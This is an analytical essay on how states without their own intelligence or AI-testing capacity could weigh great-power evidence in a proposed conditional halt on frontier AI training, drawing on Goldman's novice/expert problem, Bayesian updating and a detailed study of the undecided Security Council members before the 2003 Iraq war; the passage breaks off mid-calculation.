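# How states without intelligence services or AI evaluators judge great-power evidence about AI

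## Judging a claim whose source a state cannot see

A conditional halt is an agreement among states to stop training advanced AI if, and only if, some system turns out to have crossed a stated level of ability, called the capability threshold. The threshold might concern how well a system can break into computer networks, how much it can help someone build a biological weapon, or how far it can develop its own successors without people, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few firms in the United States and China build nearly all of them.

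No such treaty is in force, but governments discussed what one might contain in the autumn of 2026. By late September, a group of heads of state had issued a joint statement, "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models". Brakel's *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive self improvement* (2026) responded to it on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning non-profit. In AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026), three civil-society groups urged governments at the UN General Assembly to limit recursive self-improvement. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to agree a compact on AI when Britain chairs the group in 2027. One of his principles, as reported in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, is that independent experts can check whether developers are managing the risks.

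A conditional halt is hard to check because it depends on what an AI system can do, and an ability cannot be seen from outside in the way that a building or a missile can. A simple cap on the computing power that a company may use for training requires no judgement about what the resulting model can do. For a conditional halt to start, someone has to examine the evidence and formally find that a system has crossed the line that triggers it. Even the wording of that line can be contested. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, discusses how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, which matters because companies already use their models to help build the next ones.

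Findings will also usually be uncertain. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026), the British government's body for testing AI models, sent Burnham a letter on where the technology was heading. He read its conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. The institute's staff believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. These are some of the best-placed evaluators in any government. A dependent state, one that cannot itself collect or test the evidence on which others ask it to decide, would have to vote on a judgement like theirs, hedges included, and perhaps without the tests behind it.

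### Intelligence and evaluation

The evidence for a finding can come from two very different activities. The first is evaluation. When a company announces a model and lets outsiders work with it, evaluators can set it tasks and score the results. They can also plot a trend over several generations of models, as the AI Security Institute did for cyberattack. It found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could finish on its own was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it put the doubling time at under five months. Another team with access to the same model can repeat an evaluation by running the same tasks. If it gets a different score, the two teams can compare how they prompted the model, what tools they gave it and whether the company had switched off its safeguards.

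If a company or government denies that a model exists, outsiders cannot test it. The remaining evidence is intelligence, such as an intercepted message, a report from an agent inside the project, or a satellite image of a new data centre. States call the remote collection they do with their own satellites and sensors "national technical means". No second team can repeat an intercept, and the government that holds it will rarely show the original, because that would reveal to the target which channel to close or which employee to arrest. Other governments therefore usually receive the conclusion without the evidence behind it.

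Satellite images are somewhat easier to evaluate, because commercial firms sell them and a second analyst can examine the same roof and cooling plant. But an image of a data centre does not show what the machines inside are training, let alone how capable the resulting model is.

Intelligence and evaluation results can also mix. An accuser might claim to have intercepted the hidden project's own test scores. The scores would have come from an evaluation, but for everyone except the accuser they would be intelligence, and no easier to check than a rumour about the project.

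If evaluators get a model to carry out a dangerous task, they have shown that it can, but if they fail, the model may lack the ability or they may have lacked the skill or time to bring it out. A failed attempt is therefore weaker evidence about whether a model has crossed a threshold than a successful one. How much weaker depends on how hard the evaluators tried, which dependent states have little means of judging.

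### Who can collect and who can test

Few states can collect much intelligence of this kind. The United States and China operate the largest fleets of reconnaissance satellites, and Russia, France, Israel, India and some others have smaller ones. American agencies share much of what they collect with Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Most other governments' intelligence services watch their own region and domestic opposition, and would learn of a secret training run on another continent only if someone told them.

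AI evaluation capacity is newer than intelligence capacity and no more widespread. Public figures on it are patchy, and the fullest comparison, an August 2026 post on the personal blog veda.ng, takes its numbers second-hand from official pages and think tanks. Britain is better documented. Its AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff and priority access to top models. In October 2026 the government added £120 million to the institute's funding, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* and techUK's *Budget Bytes*. The figure for Australia's young institute comes from another personal blog, hey.paris.

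| Body | Staff | Money | What it can do with models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical | £120m added in October 2026 | Tests the strongest models before release, with developers' consent | AI Security Institute; The Straits Times |
| EU AI Office | More than 125 in all; recruiting about 40 for enforcement | €46.5m to set it up in 2024 | Since 2 August 2026 can demand files, inspect, restrict a release and fine | veda.ng |
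| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | No public headcount | About $15m for fiscal 2026 (Institute for Progress estimate) | Voluntary standards; unclassified tests of US and foreign models | veda.ng |
| Japan's institute | About 23 | Government promised to double it | No figure | veda.ng |
| Singapore's institute | No figure | About S$10m a year | No figure | veda.ng |
| India's institute | No figure | At most ₹20.46 crore, 0.2% of the national AI programme | No published series of tests | veda.ng |
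| Australia's institute | No figure | A$29.9m | No figure | hey.paris |

Legal powers and location affect what a body can find out as much as money and staff do. Britain has evaluators, but no statute forces companies to hand over their models, so it tests models only when companies agree. The EU has such a statute but is still hiring people to use it. The American centre is small given that the United States hosts most of the leading developers, but the government also has intelligence agencies and other ways to put pressure on firms on its soil.

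Few states have an AI safety institute. Digital Watch's *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?* counts ten members in the international network of these institutes, including the EU and only one African country, Kenya. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* adds a second wave that includes India, Germany, Brazil and Israel. The Global South alone has more than 130 countries, according to *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024).

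Most states lack the computing hardware to test frontier models, as well as the testers. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, cite a directory that lists over 4,438 data centres in the United States, around 369 in China and about 260 in the whole of Africa. (Stanford's AI Index, which they also cite, puts the American figure above 5,400.) They argue that getting developing countries onto a list of signatories is easy, but that inclusion means little until those countries can evaluate models for themselves. If a developer gave a complete frontier model to a typical signatory of a halt agreement, the signatory would need a large cluster of specialised chips to run it and a team that knew how to test it.

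Two developments narrow the gap a little. Burnham has said that Britain will open its institute's expertise to other countries, which would give dependent states a second tester to consult, although they would then depend on Britain. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are also spreading. The AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. A middling state with some computing power can therefore see for itself, without anyone's permission, roughly where the frontier stood half a year ago. That is too late to settle a vote on the newest model, but it helps the state judge how plausible an accusation is to begin with.

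### Goldman's novice

A dependent state faces what philosophers call the novice/expert problem, in which a person with no competence in a field has to choose between specialists who contradict each other. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, gave the problem its standard form by asking whether a layperson can be justified in trusting one specialist more than the other while remaining a layperson. The philosopher John Hardwig had called such trust blind. Goldman thought that too strong, because a novice may lack the expert's reasons for a conclusion and still have reasons to believe that the expert has good ones.

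He named five places to look for them:

- the arguments that the rivals give for their own view and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals by people who can judge experts, including formal credentials;
- evidence of interests and biases;
- past track records.

Goldman was thinking of disputes like one between two expert witnesses before a jury, where most of the material is in principle open. Secrecy weakens some of the five signs much more than others.

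Secrecy does the most damage to a state's ability to judge a claim by the arguments for it. Goldman separates esoteric statements, which only specialists can check, from exoteric ones, which anybody can. A novice who cannot follow the esoteric part of a debate may still notice that one side answers every objection and the other never does, and may take this as a sign that the first side knows more. This sign is weaker when the evidence is secret, because an accuser can respond to any awkward question by saying the answer is classified, and the novice cannot tell whether the accuser has a strong answer or none. Goldman also warns that quick, smooth answers may show only good coaching, which governments can afford.

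A state can judge AI evaluators fairly well by their credentials, because outsiders can look up their staff's careers and academics can criticise their published methods. Intelligence services have no outside body to accredit them, and their reputations rest on size and past performance.

A state can learn about an accuser's interests without access to the secret, and Goldman thinks this is among the easiest kinds of information for a novice to obtain. He cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies funded by non-profit bodies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Similarly, any state can see that Washington would gain if China had to stop training, and that China would gain if the United States had to. A government that reports its own country's company for crossing a threshold is making an admission against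 its own interest, so a dependent state can give the report more weight. In a dispute between two great powers, however, both have an interest in the outcome, so interests alone do not show which to believe.

Goldman thinks track record is perhaps the novice's best sign of expertise. A claim that only experts can judge today may be one that anyone can check later. Hardly anyone can predict an eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130, but on the day anyone in the street there will be able to say whether the prediction was right. If a forecaster keeps passing such checks, a novice can know that the forecaster has some special competence without sharing it. Secret claims sometimes become checkable too, when inspectors gain entry or archives open. But a bare claim that a project crossed a threshold is either true or false, so one correct call may be luck. A government that also correctly named the site, the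 number of chips and the month would earn much more trust.

Goldman's comparison with eyewitnesses also offers a useful check that a dependent state can still make without seeing the evidence. Jurors who did not see the crime can ask whether the witness was there and had good eyesight. Likewise, the state can ask whether the accuser had any plausible way of knowing, such as satellites that pass over the site or companies that once had access to the model.

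Applying some of the signs takes expertise too, since a novice has to know which credentials count and which past predictions were hard. This is a problem for AI, where few foreign ministries could say which test scores would have been surprising. It does not apply to interests or opportunity, which diplomats judge for a living. Goldman called the result "a cause for neither elation nor gloom".

### When several governments agree

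Secrecy makes agreement among governments the most misleading sign that a claim is true, because outsiders can see the agreement but not how each government reached its view. Without that information, a state cannot tell whether five governments declaring the same conclusion are better evidence than one.

Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence. Suppose a dependent state initially thinks it 20% likely that a hidden project crossed the threshold, which is odds of 1 to 4. A foreign service then reports that the project did cross it. The state judges that it would receive such a report with 80% probability if the claim were true and 20% probability if it were false. The ratio of these two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is 4. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives new odds of 4 to 4, or a probability of 50%.

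Two more services then report the same thing. If all three gathered their evidence separately, the state multiplies the odds by 4 for each report, or by 64 in total. The odds become 64 to 4, or 16 to 1, which is a probability of 16/17, about 94%.

But suppose the second and third services merely passed on what the first told them. For two reports X and Y, the combined likelihood ratio is

[P(X | true) / P(X | false)] × [P(Y | X, true) / P(Y | X, false)]

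where the second bracket compares how likely Y is, given that X has already been made, when the claim is true and when it is false. A service that always repeats X will do so in both cases. The second bracket is 1 divided by 1, and Y adds nothing. Three copies of the report leave the state at 50%, exactly where one left it. Goldman points out that the copying need not be total. A service that repeats its ally's reports only 80% of the time also adds nothing, provided that it does so 80% of the time whether the claim is true or false. His name for such a source is a non-discriminating reflector.

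Real services fall between the extremes. Suppose an ally's analysts examine the first report and endorse it with 90% probability if it is true and 60% if it is false. Each such endorsement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. For simplicity, the figures in the middle column below treat the third service's check as independent of the second's.

| Reports | Independent | Partly dependent (1.5 for each after the first) | Copies |
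|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Two | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| Three | 94% | 69% | 50% |

Intelligence officers call the copying problem circular reporting. A well-known instance is the forged documents about uranium from Niger, which circulated before the Iraq war of 2003. Agreement between two services with separate sources is therefore stronger evidence than agreement among ten that share one source.

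The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that sources may be assumed independent when there is no evidence to the contrary. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in the same field are very often influenced by a common third party even when they don't influence each other. His objection is even stronger for governments with standing arrangements to share intelligence. A dependent state can ask each of these governments whether its service collected its own evidence or is relying on someone else's, which a government can often answer without exposing an agent. If a government refuses to answer, the state has a reason to give its support close to no weight.

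### How probable is probable enough

Once a state has estimated how likely a claim is to be true, it still has to decide how likely the claim must be for the state to base its vote on it. That threshold depends on how bad it would be to accept a false claim or reject a true one.

Let p be the probability that the system crossed the threshold. Let C be the cost of a needless halt, in lost research and lost income, and H the harm of a missed one, counted net of what the halt itself would have cost. If the state supports a halt, it loses C in the case where the system was harmless, an expected loss of (1 − p) × C. If it opposes one, it loses H in the case where the system was dangerous, an expected loss of p × H. A halt is the better choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to

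p > C / (C + H)

With C = 1 and H = 9, a missed halt is nine times as bad as a needless one, so the bar is 10%.

A bar this low in practice moves the burden of proof onto the accused. The state in the example began at 20%, already above the 10% bar, so it would have supported a halt before any service reported anything. To change its vote, the accused would have to bring the state's estimate below that level with evidence that has a likelihood ratio under about 0.44, for instance by letting outside evaluators test the model.

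A low bar also makes a state easy to sway. Suppose a state votes for a halt if it thinks an accusation is at least 10% likely to be true, and its initial estimate is 5%. A single report with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises that estimate to 17%, so the state votes for the halt. But if the accuser is so hostile that it would have made the accusation with 60% probability even without grounds, and 80% with them, the ratio is only 1.33 and the estimate stays below 7%. The state's judgement about the accuser's interests therefore reduces the weight it gives the report, but doesn't change the 10% bar.

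C and H differ from state to state. Abungu and colleagues argue that highly capable AI would disproportionately harm countries in the Global South, through lost export work, deadlier armed conflict and entrenched authoritarian rule, among other routes. For a government that accepts this, H is large and the bar is low. Cai and Guan describe most members of the African Union as putting development first in their AI policy, and a government that hopes AI will improve its clinics and schools may also rate C high. A country whose pension funds hold shares in AI companies has another reason to rate C high.

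Suppose that for a second state, a needless halt is three times as bad as a missed one, so it needs to be 75% confident in the claim to vote for a halt. It sees the same single report as the first state, reaches the same 50%, and votes against. Three independent reports would persuade it to vote for a halt, but three copies of one report should not. The two governments vote differently even though they agree about the evidence, and neither has favoured anybody.

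For a halt agreement, a decision is partisan if it would change with the identity of the accuser or the accused while the evidence stayed the same. A state can test for this by swapping the names. If it would support a halt on certain evidence from Washington against a Chinese laboratory, it should support one on equivalent evidence from Beijing against an American laboratory. Evidence is equivalent only if the accusers' records, interests and access are also comparable. A government that discounts one accuser because its last two claims proved false is judging by track record, which Goldman considers the best sign, and is not partisan as long as it would discount the other for the same failures.

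However, the costs counted under C can hide partisanship. A small state may expect its main trading partner to punish it for an unfavorable vote, and it can correctly count that punishment under C. By this definition the state is still partisan, even though it weighed the evidence honestly, because its vote would change if the names were swapped. The same is true of a government that fears a dangerous model in a rival's hands but not an equally dangerous one in an ally's. A single vote will rarely show which kind of reasoning produced it. Identifying the reasoning requires comparing votes on at least two accusations of similar strength made in opposite directions.

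## Iraq 2003: six undecided Security Council members and evidence they could not test

In early 2003 the United States and Britain asked the UN Security Council to accept that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to revive its nuclear programme. Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea, Mexico and Pakistan, which all had votes on the Council, were undecided. None had the satellites, intercepts or agents behind the accusation, so all six depended on other states' evidence.

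In November 2002 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a final opportunity to disarm and sent weapons inspectors back after four years away. Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat, ran UNMOVIC, the UN commission that looked for chemical and biological weapons and banned missiles. Mohamed ElBaradei ran the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which handled nuclear questions. The United States and Britain, joined by Spain, then sought a second resolution that would clear the way for war.

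A resolution needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. The three sponsors and Bulgaria had four votes between them. France, Russia, China, Germany and Syria opposed the sponsors, who therefore needed five of the six undecided members.

The United States, Britain and Spain tabled a revised draft resolution on 7 March. *Development of UK strategy and options, 1 February to 7 March 2003*, a section of the British Iraq Inquiry's 2016 report (the Chilcot report), gives its terms. Under the draft, Iraq would have failed to take its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by 17 March that it was cooperating fully. The United States or Britain could presumably have vetoed that conclusion. A government that voted for the draft would therefore have come close to letting the accusers decide whether Iraq was cooperating.

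### Powell's presentation and the inspectors' reports

Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, presented his government's case to the Council on 5 February, with the CIA director sitting behind him. For more than an hour he played recordings of Iraqi officers, showed satellite photographs and described what defectors and agents had told Western intelligence services. He told the members that solid sources backed every statement he made.

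The six could check almost none of Powell's evidence. They could listen to the recordings, but they could not tell who was speaking or what the speakers had in mind. In Powell's reading of one recording, an officer at headquarters ordered a subordinate to clean out the scrap areas and make sure that nothing was there. In the State Department's own translation, the officer asked only for an inspection of those areas and said nothing about making sure they were empty. An Arabic speaker in any of the six delegations could have caught the difference by listening to the tape.

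The inspectors were able to assess the photographs. Powell showed two pictures of a munitions depot where, he said, Iraq had cleaned up traces of chemical weapons before an inspection. Blix's teams knew the depot, and on 14 February Blix told the Council that the pictures were taken several weeks apart and that the movements in them could as easily have been routine.

The sponsors also lobbied the six in private. The Iraq Inquiry describes a conversation between Tony Blair, the British prime minister, and Ricardo Lagos, the president of Chile. Blair recommended that Chile look again at a 1999 report by UNSCOM, the inspection body that UNMOVIC replaced. Chile could read this UN document without anyone's help. It set out what Iraq had failed to account for, such as biological growth media and nerve agent. A gap in the accounts may mean hidden weapons, or that somebody destroyed them and kept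 poor records.

Only the inspectors answered to the whole Council, and their reports changed over the winter. On 27 January Blix said that Iraq still did not seem to have genuinely accepted that it must disarm. By 7 March his tone was milder, as delegations recalled a few days later in the UN Security Council's *4717th meeting* (2003). He reported "an acceleration of initiatives from the Iraqi side" since the end of January, and called the destruction of Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles "a substantial measure of disarmament". But he said that these steps were not the immediate cooperation the resolution demanded, and that the remaining work would take months. ElBaradei was firmer, saying that after three months of intrusive inspections the IAEA had found no evidence or plausible indication that Iraq had revived a nuclear-weapon programme.

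### Uranium, tubes and trailers

The claim that Iraq was buying uranium in Africa reached Washington from Italian military intelligence, which told the CIA between late 2001 and early 2002 that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq several hundred tonnes a year. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers that purported to document the deal. By then the British government had published a dossier alleging that Iraq had sought significant quantities of uranium from Africa. In January 2003 President Bush repeated the allegation and attributed it to the British government.

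The United States gave the IAEA copies of the documents on 4 February, the day before Powell spoke. Powell left the uranium claim out of his presentation. The agency's staff compared the letterheads, signatures and officials' names with genuine correspondence from Niger. One letter, dated 2000, carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. On 7 March ElBaradei told the Council that the documents were not authentic and that outside experts agreed.

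This was the easiest test in the affair, and it required no secret information. Washington had held copies of the papers for four months. If anyone had shown them to officials in Guinea or Cameroon, both French-speaking African states, those officials could probably have done the test with a few telephone calls to Niamey.

The forgery did not fully disprove the claim. Lord Butler's review of British intelligence, which reported in 2004, held that the British allegation was well founded, because London had separate reports about a visit by Iraqi officials to Niger in 1999 and had not seen the forged papers when it drew its conclusion. But London had not shown the inspectors those reports, so on 7 March the six knew that the papers were forged and had no means of testing the other British evidence. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, found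 no evidence that Iraq had sought uranium abroad after 1991.

The aluminium tubes were real, but American experts disagreed about their purpose. In 2001 the United States arranged for a shipment of high-strength tubes, 81 millimetres across, to be seized in Jordan on its way to Iraq. CIA analysts thought that Iraq wanted them as rotors for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought that they were casings for artillery rockets. Powell acknowledged to the Council that experts disagreed, but said that most American experts favoured centrifuges. A foreign minister could not tell from this that the minority included the Energy Department specialists, who knew centrifuges best. A diligent embassy in Washington could have found out, though, because newspapers had reported the dissent months earlier.

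The IAEA could test the claim that Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for centrifuges, because its inspectors could visit the rocket factory, read the purchase records and interview the engineers. Iraq already made a rocket of exactly the same diameter as the tubes. ElBaradei reported on 7 March that the tubes probably had nothing to do with centrifuges, and that Iraq would have struggled to redesign them for that use. Investigators reached the same conclusion after the war.

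Powell's third and most vivid claim was that Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for making germ weapons, mounted on trucks and rail cars. He showed drawings of them and cited four human sources, who would have been strong evidence by the previous section's calculation if they were independent. In 2005, the commission Bush had appointed under Charles Robb and Laurence Silberman found that Powell did not have four independent witnesses.

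The case rested overwhelmingly on an Iraqi chemical engineer, code-named Curveball, who had sought asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated roughly a hundred reports from him. The Germans did not let American officers interrogate him until 2004. Two of the other three sources had supplied a single report each, and one of these two, an asylum seeker, later retracted it. The third was an Iraqi major whom an exile group had introduced to the Americans. The Defense Intelligence Agency issued a notice in May 2002 calling him a fabricator, but no one withdrew his original report, and analysts kept using it.

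Inspectors could test one part of Curveball's story because he had said which building near Baghdad the trailers drove in and out of. Satellite images showed a wall blocking the route, and American analysts had guessed that it was temporary. UNMOVIC went to the site within days of Powell's presentation and found that the wall was permanent and that nothing there supported the story. On 7 March Blix told the Council that his teams had looked for mobile production facilities at declared and undeclared sites and had found food-testing laboratories, workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment. In 2011 Curveball admitted to *The Guardian* that he had made the factories up.

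Goldman's advice to ask whether a witness was in a position to know is of some use here, but it would not have been enough for the six, because Curveball was a real chemical engineer who had worked at the site. It would have helped them to know which intelligence service had him as a source. He was the main witness for the most frightening claim in Powell's speech, and his handlers were German. German officials had told the Americans that they could not verify his account. Germany sat on the Council, had chaired it in February and opposed the war, so the six could have asked its delegation whether the account had been verified.

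### Few sources that looked like many

The Robb-Silberman commission concluded that American intelligence had been "dead wrong" in almost all its pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. It partly blamed repetition in the president's daily briefings, which, with their alarming headlines, had left an impression of many corroborating reports when there were very few sources. If the president could be misled in this way despite his right to see all the intelligence, diplomats from Guinea or Angola had little chance of counting the sources correctly.

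The uranium story spread in the same way. By the end of January 2003, a delegate could have heard it from the British dossier, a State Department fact sheet and the US president. Washington drew on Italian reports based on the forged papers, and the president publicly cited Britain. Britain drew on other reports that it would not share. Outsiders could not tell how much these sources overlapped.

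Lord Butler's review checked the British sources one by one after the war. One main agent had passed on things he had only heard in his circle. There were serious doubts about another's sub-source, and the Secret Intelligence Service withdrew a third agent's reports as unreliable. The two main agents still considered reliable after the check had given the less worrying picture of Iraq's chemical and biological weapons. The dossier's readers could not tell that the alarming claims came disproportionately from the weak sources.

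In 2016, Chilcot said that the British government had presented its judgements about Iraq's weapons with a certainty that was not justified. Most of the caveats in the original assessments were gone before the claims reached Parliament or the Security Council. Without them, a state that relies on another's intelligence lacks the information it most needs to judge how likely the claims are to be true.

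### The sites that intelligence named

Intelligence services also gave the inspectors lists of places to search, and each search tested the services' information. UNMOVIC arrived without notice, usually got in promptly, and saw no convincing evidence that the Iraqis knew in advance when its teams were coming. Blix told the Council on 14 February that one tip had led to a private house with papers about uranium enrichment, and that others had led to sites where the teams found nothing banned.

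Hans Blix gave his count only in June, after the invasion. He told the BBC that his teams had gone to a great many sites on the advice of intelligence services, had found anything at all at only three, and had found no weapons of mass destruction at any. He said this had shaken him. His later accounts put the number of sites visited on that advice at a few dozen.

A rough calculation shows how much a state could have inferred from the inspection results. Suppose that all the tips were sound, but that Iraq hid its weapons so well that a surprise visit to the right place would find one only one time in ten. If the visits were independent, the chance that thirty of them would find no banned weapons is 0.9^30, or about 4%. The results were therefore strong evidence against the quality of the tips, but weaker evidence against the accusation itself, since Iraq might have kept its weapons somewhere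 that no intelligence service knew about. Still, when a government claims to know that weapons exist but cannot say where any of them are, other states have reason to doubt the basis for its claim.

If the six had judged by track record, as Goldman recommends, they would have distrusted Iraq and the IAEA, both of which turned out to be right. Iraq had hidden its biological programme from inspectors until 1995, so its denials had little credibility. The IAEA had missed much of Iraq's secret nuclear work before 1991, and Vice-President Dick Cheney cited that failure on television on 16 March to dismiss ElBaradei. Mohammed Aldouri, Iraq's ambassador, told the UN Security Council on 12 March that Iraq had destroyed its weapons unilaterally in 1991 and needed time to find proof. The Iraq Survey Group later came to much the same conclusion about the stockpiles.

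More recent conduct was a better guide. In February, reporters and academics found that a new British dossier had copied long passages from a graduate student's work. According to the UN Security Council record, Aldouri raised this and the forged Niger papers with the Council on 11 March. None of the 25 other delegations that spoke on 12 March mentioned the forgery. The point may have carried less weight because Iraq made it.

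### The price of a vote

All six had something to lose by opposing the United States. The usual cautionary example was Yemen, which voted in 1990 against the resolution authorising the Gulf War. An American diplomat told Yemen's ambassador that it was the most expensive vote he had ever cast, and Washington cut off about $70 million in aid.

Chile had just negotiated a free-trade agreement that the United States had yet to sign. Mexico sent more than four fifths of its exports to the United States and hoped for a deal on migration. Guinea and Cameroon had duty-free access to the American market under the African Growth and Opportunity Act, a trade law that excludes countries whose activities undermine American foreign policy interests. Angola was coming out of a long civil war, needed money to rebuild, and wanted to join the same scheme. Pakistan depended on American aid and debt relief that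 had resumed after the attacks of September 2001. On 14 March, while the draft resolution was still before the Council, Bush waived the sanctions imposed on Pakistan after its 1999 military coup.

France lobbied against the American and British position. Its foreign minister, Dominique de Villepin, toured Angola, Cameroon and Guinea in the second week of March, and a British minister and an American official visited the same countries. President Jacques Chirac sent an emissary to win over Chile's president, Ricardo Lagos, according to the Iraq Inquiry.

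Some of the pressure was covert. On 2 March *The Observer* published a leaked memo, dated 31 January, in which a US National Security Agency official announced a surge in interception of Council members' communications to learn how they planned to vote and what would influence them. The official named Angola, Cameroon, Chile, Guinea and Bulgaria and asked for extra attention to Pakistan. Katharine Gun, a translator at the British signals intelligence agency, had leaked the memo. British prosecutors charged her but dropped the case in 2004. Mexico was not on the list, but its ambassador, Adolfo Aguilar Zinser, told *The Observer* in 2004 that the six had met privately to work on a compromise text, and that an American diplomat had phoned him early the next morning to call the text unacceptable.

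The United States would not show the six its sources, yet it was apparently spying on their deliberations. This put them at a disadvantage in any bargaining, and a state that discovers a partner is spying on it seems unlikely to trust that partner's secret evidence more.

Aldouri claimed on 12 March that Washington and London had compelled small states to support the draft and had paid some of them. He meant countries outside the Council that had spoken for the draft, and he was not a neutral witness. Pressure on the six evidently fell short, since none of them publicly promised the sponsors its vote. Public opinion in their own countries also opposed Washington, most obviously in Mexico and Chile.

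### What the six said

All six spoke at the ministerial meeting of 7 March, represented by the foreign ministers of Mexico, Chile and Guinea, Angola's deputy foreign minister, and the ambassadors of Cameroon and Pakistan (United Nations, 2003). The public debate on 11 and 12 March was for countries without a seat on the Council, so of the six only Guinea's ambassador, who presided, spoke. Their position is clearest in statements made over several weeks. UN News reported Pakistan's on 7 March, and the rest come from the inquiry's summaries and from what other delegations repeated.

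| Country | What its envoy said | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angola | The Council could not say that Iraq was free of banned weapons, nor "unequivocally" that it was fully armed with them | February | Iraq Inquiry |
| Cameroon | Proposed more robust inspections; further non-compliance would be "one violation too many" | February | Iraq Inquiry |
| Guinea | Inspections should continue, though not indefinitely; Iraq must end its delaying tactics | February | Iraq Inquiry |
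| Chile | Hoped for a resolution that could win unanimous support, as Resolution 1441 had | Before 12 March | UN Security Council, quoting Venezuela |
| Pakistan | Iraq must comply fully, but posed no imminent threat; delay would cost much less than war | 7 March | UN News |
| Mexico | The UN could have disarmed Iraq peacefully | 19 March | Iraq Inquiry |

None of the six declared that Iraq had no banned weapons, and few governments anywhere believed that. All six wanted more time, with some limit on it. On 12 March, Malawi's ambassador took the same position on behalf of the African Group, which included Angola, Cameroon and Guinea. He called the 17 March deadline unrealistic but accepted that inspections could not go on forever.

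### Why no vote was held

The sponsors tried to win support by setting clearer tests of Iraq's compliance. On 12 March Straw (2003), the British foreign secretary, announced six, calling each "demanding, but deliverable". They included interviews with Iraqi scientists abroad, an account of missing anthrax, and the surrender of all mobile factories for making biological weapons. Iraq could not have met the last demand because it had no such factories. The claim that it did rested on Curveball's account and on reports that seemed to confirm it. The tests made a false intelligence claim a condition for avoiding war, and Iraq's failure to meet that condition would have counted as further evidence of concealment.

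British diplomats circulated the tests to the Council members late that evening. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK strategy and options, 8 to 20 March 2003*, records that members recognised that Britain was making a real effort to find a way forward, but that there was no breakthrough. France, Germany and Russia preferred to work from the list of remaining tasks that UNMOVIC was drawing up.

The next day Blair told his Cabinet that work on the resolution was continuing and that Blix had endorsed the tests. The Iraq Inquiry found that he did not tell ministers about the strategy he had agreed with Bush for managing the issue up to 17 March. Ministers also did not discuss what Britain would do if the attempt to secure the resolution failed. So even senior members of one sponsoring government were making decisions based on what the prime minister chose to tell them.

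Britain held out hope for Chile's vote the longest. Blair telephoned Lagos several times and offered to fly to Santiago. Lagos declined the visit and said the British deadline was too soon. Blair's team later recalled this as the moment they realised Chile would not vote with them. On 14 March Lagos proposed his own compromise, with a list of conditions and about three weeks for Iraq to meet them. The White House rejected it within hours.

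On 10 March Chirac said that France would vote no whatever the circumstances, and its veto would have defeated the draft resolution even with nine votes in favour. The British government blamed him for the draft's failure. Nine votes would still have helped Britain, which could have argued that a majority of the Council agreed and one member had obstructed it, but the sponsors never had nine. The Iraq Inquiry found that the US administration was by early March unwilling to let inspections continue or to give Blair more time, and that Britain went to war without the support of a majority of the Council. On 17 March the sponsors announced that they would not ask for a vote. A defeat would have put on record that the Council had considered the case for war and rejected it. The invasion began on 20 March.

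### Whether they judged the evidence

There is a good case that the six were mostly trying to stay out of a fight between bigger powers. Lagos seems to have resented having to cast the deciding vote. He complained to Blair that other permanent members could not abstain and say that it was not their war, and said that if Chirac disagreed with the resolution, he should veto it and not shift the responsibility on to others. Cameroon's ambassador spent much of his February speech deploring "the discord, the cacophony, indeed the confusion" among members. Nearly every statement by the six put the unity of the Council near the top, which was easier than choosing between Washington and Paris.

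The countries that did take sides on 12 March give further reason for doubt. They quoted different lines from the same page of Blix's briefing. Nicaragua, which backed a further resolution, chose the sentence saying that Iraq's steps were not immediate cooperation. Zambia, which opposed war, chose the one about the acceleration of initiatives. Inspectors had also just learned of an undeclared Iraqi drone, which Latvia's ambassador attributed to a policy of deception and Nigeria's called another milestone in the progress of inspections. Latvia was waiting for the US Senate to ratify its invitation to join NATO, and Nigeria was speaking in line with the African Union. The speeches discussed Iraq's cooperation, and few addressed whether any particular claim in Powell's presentation was true. Diplomats could assess cooperation from the inspectors' reports without secret knowledge, and the resolution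 had made it the legal question.

In February, Angola said that the Council could not establish the claim or its opposite. This was correct, and about as exact a description of the evidence as anyone gave in public at the time. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, made a more useful contribution by comparing the consequences of being wrong with those of waiting.

The reasoning behind his remark differs from the choice in the previous section, because the Council could also wait and learn more. Let p be the probability that Iraq had banned weapons, W the cost of a war fought over weapons that did not exist, and D the cost of giving inspectors a few more months, counting the risk that Iraq would use the time badly. If the inspectors could settle the matter in those months, waiting costs D whatever the truth is. Going to war at once costs W in the case where Iraq had nothing, an expected loss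 of (1 − p) × W. Waiting is the better choice when

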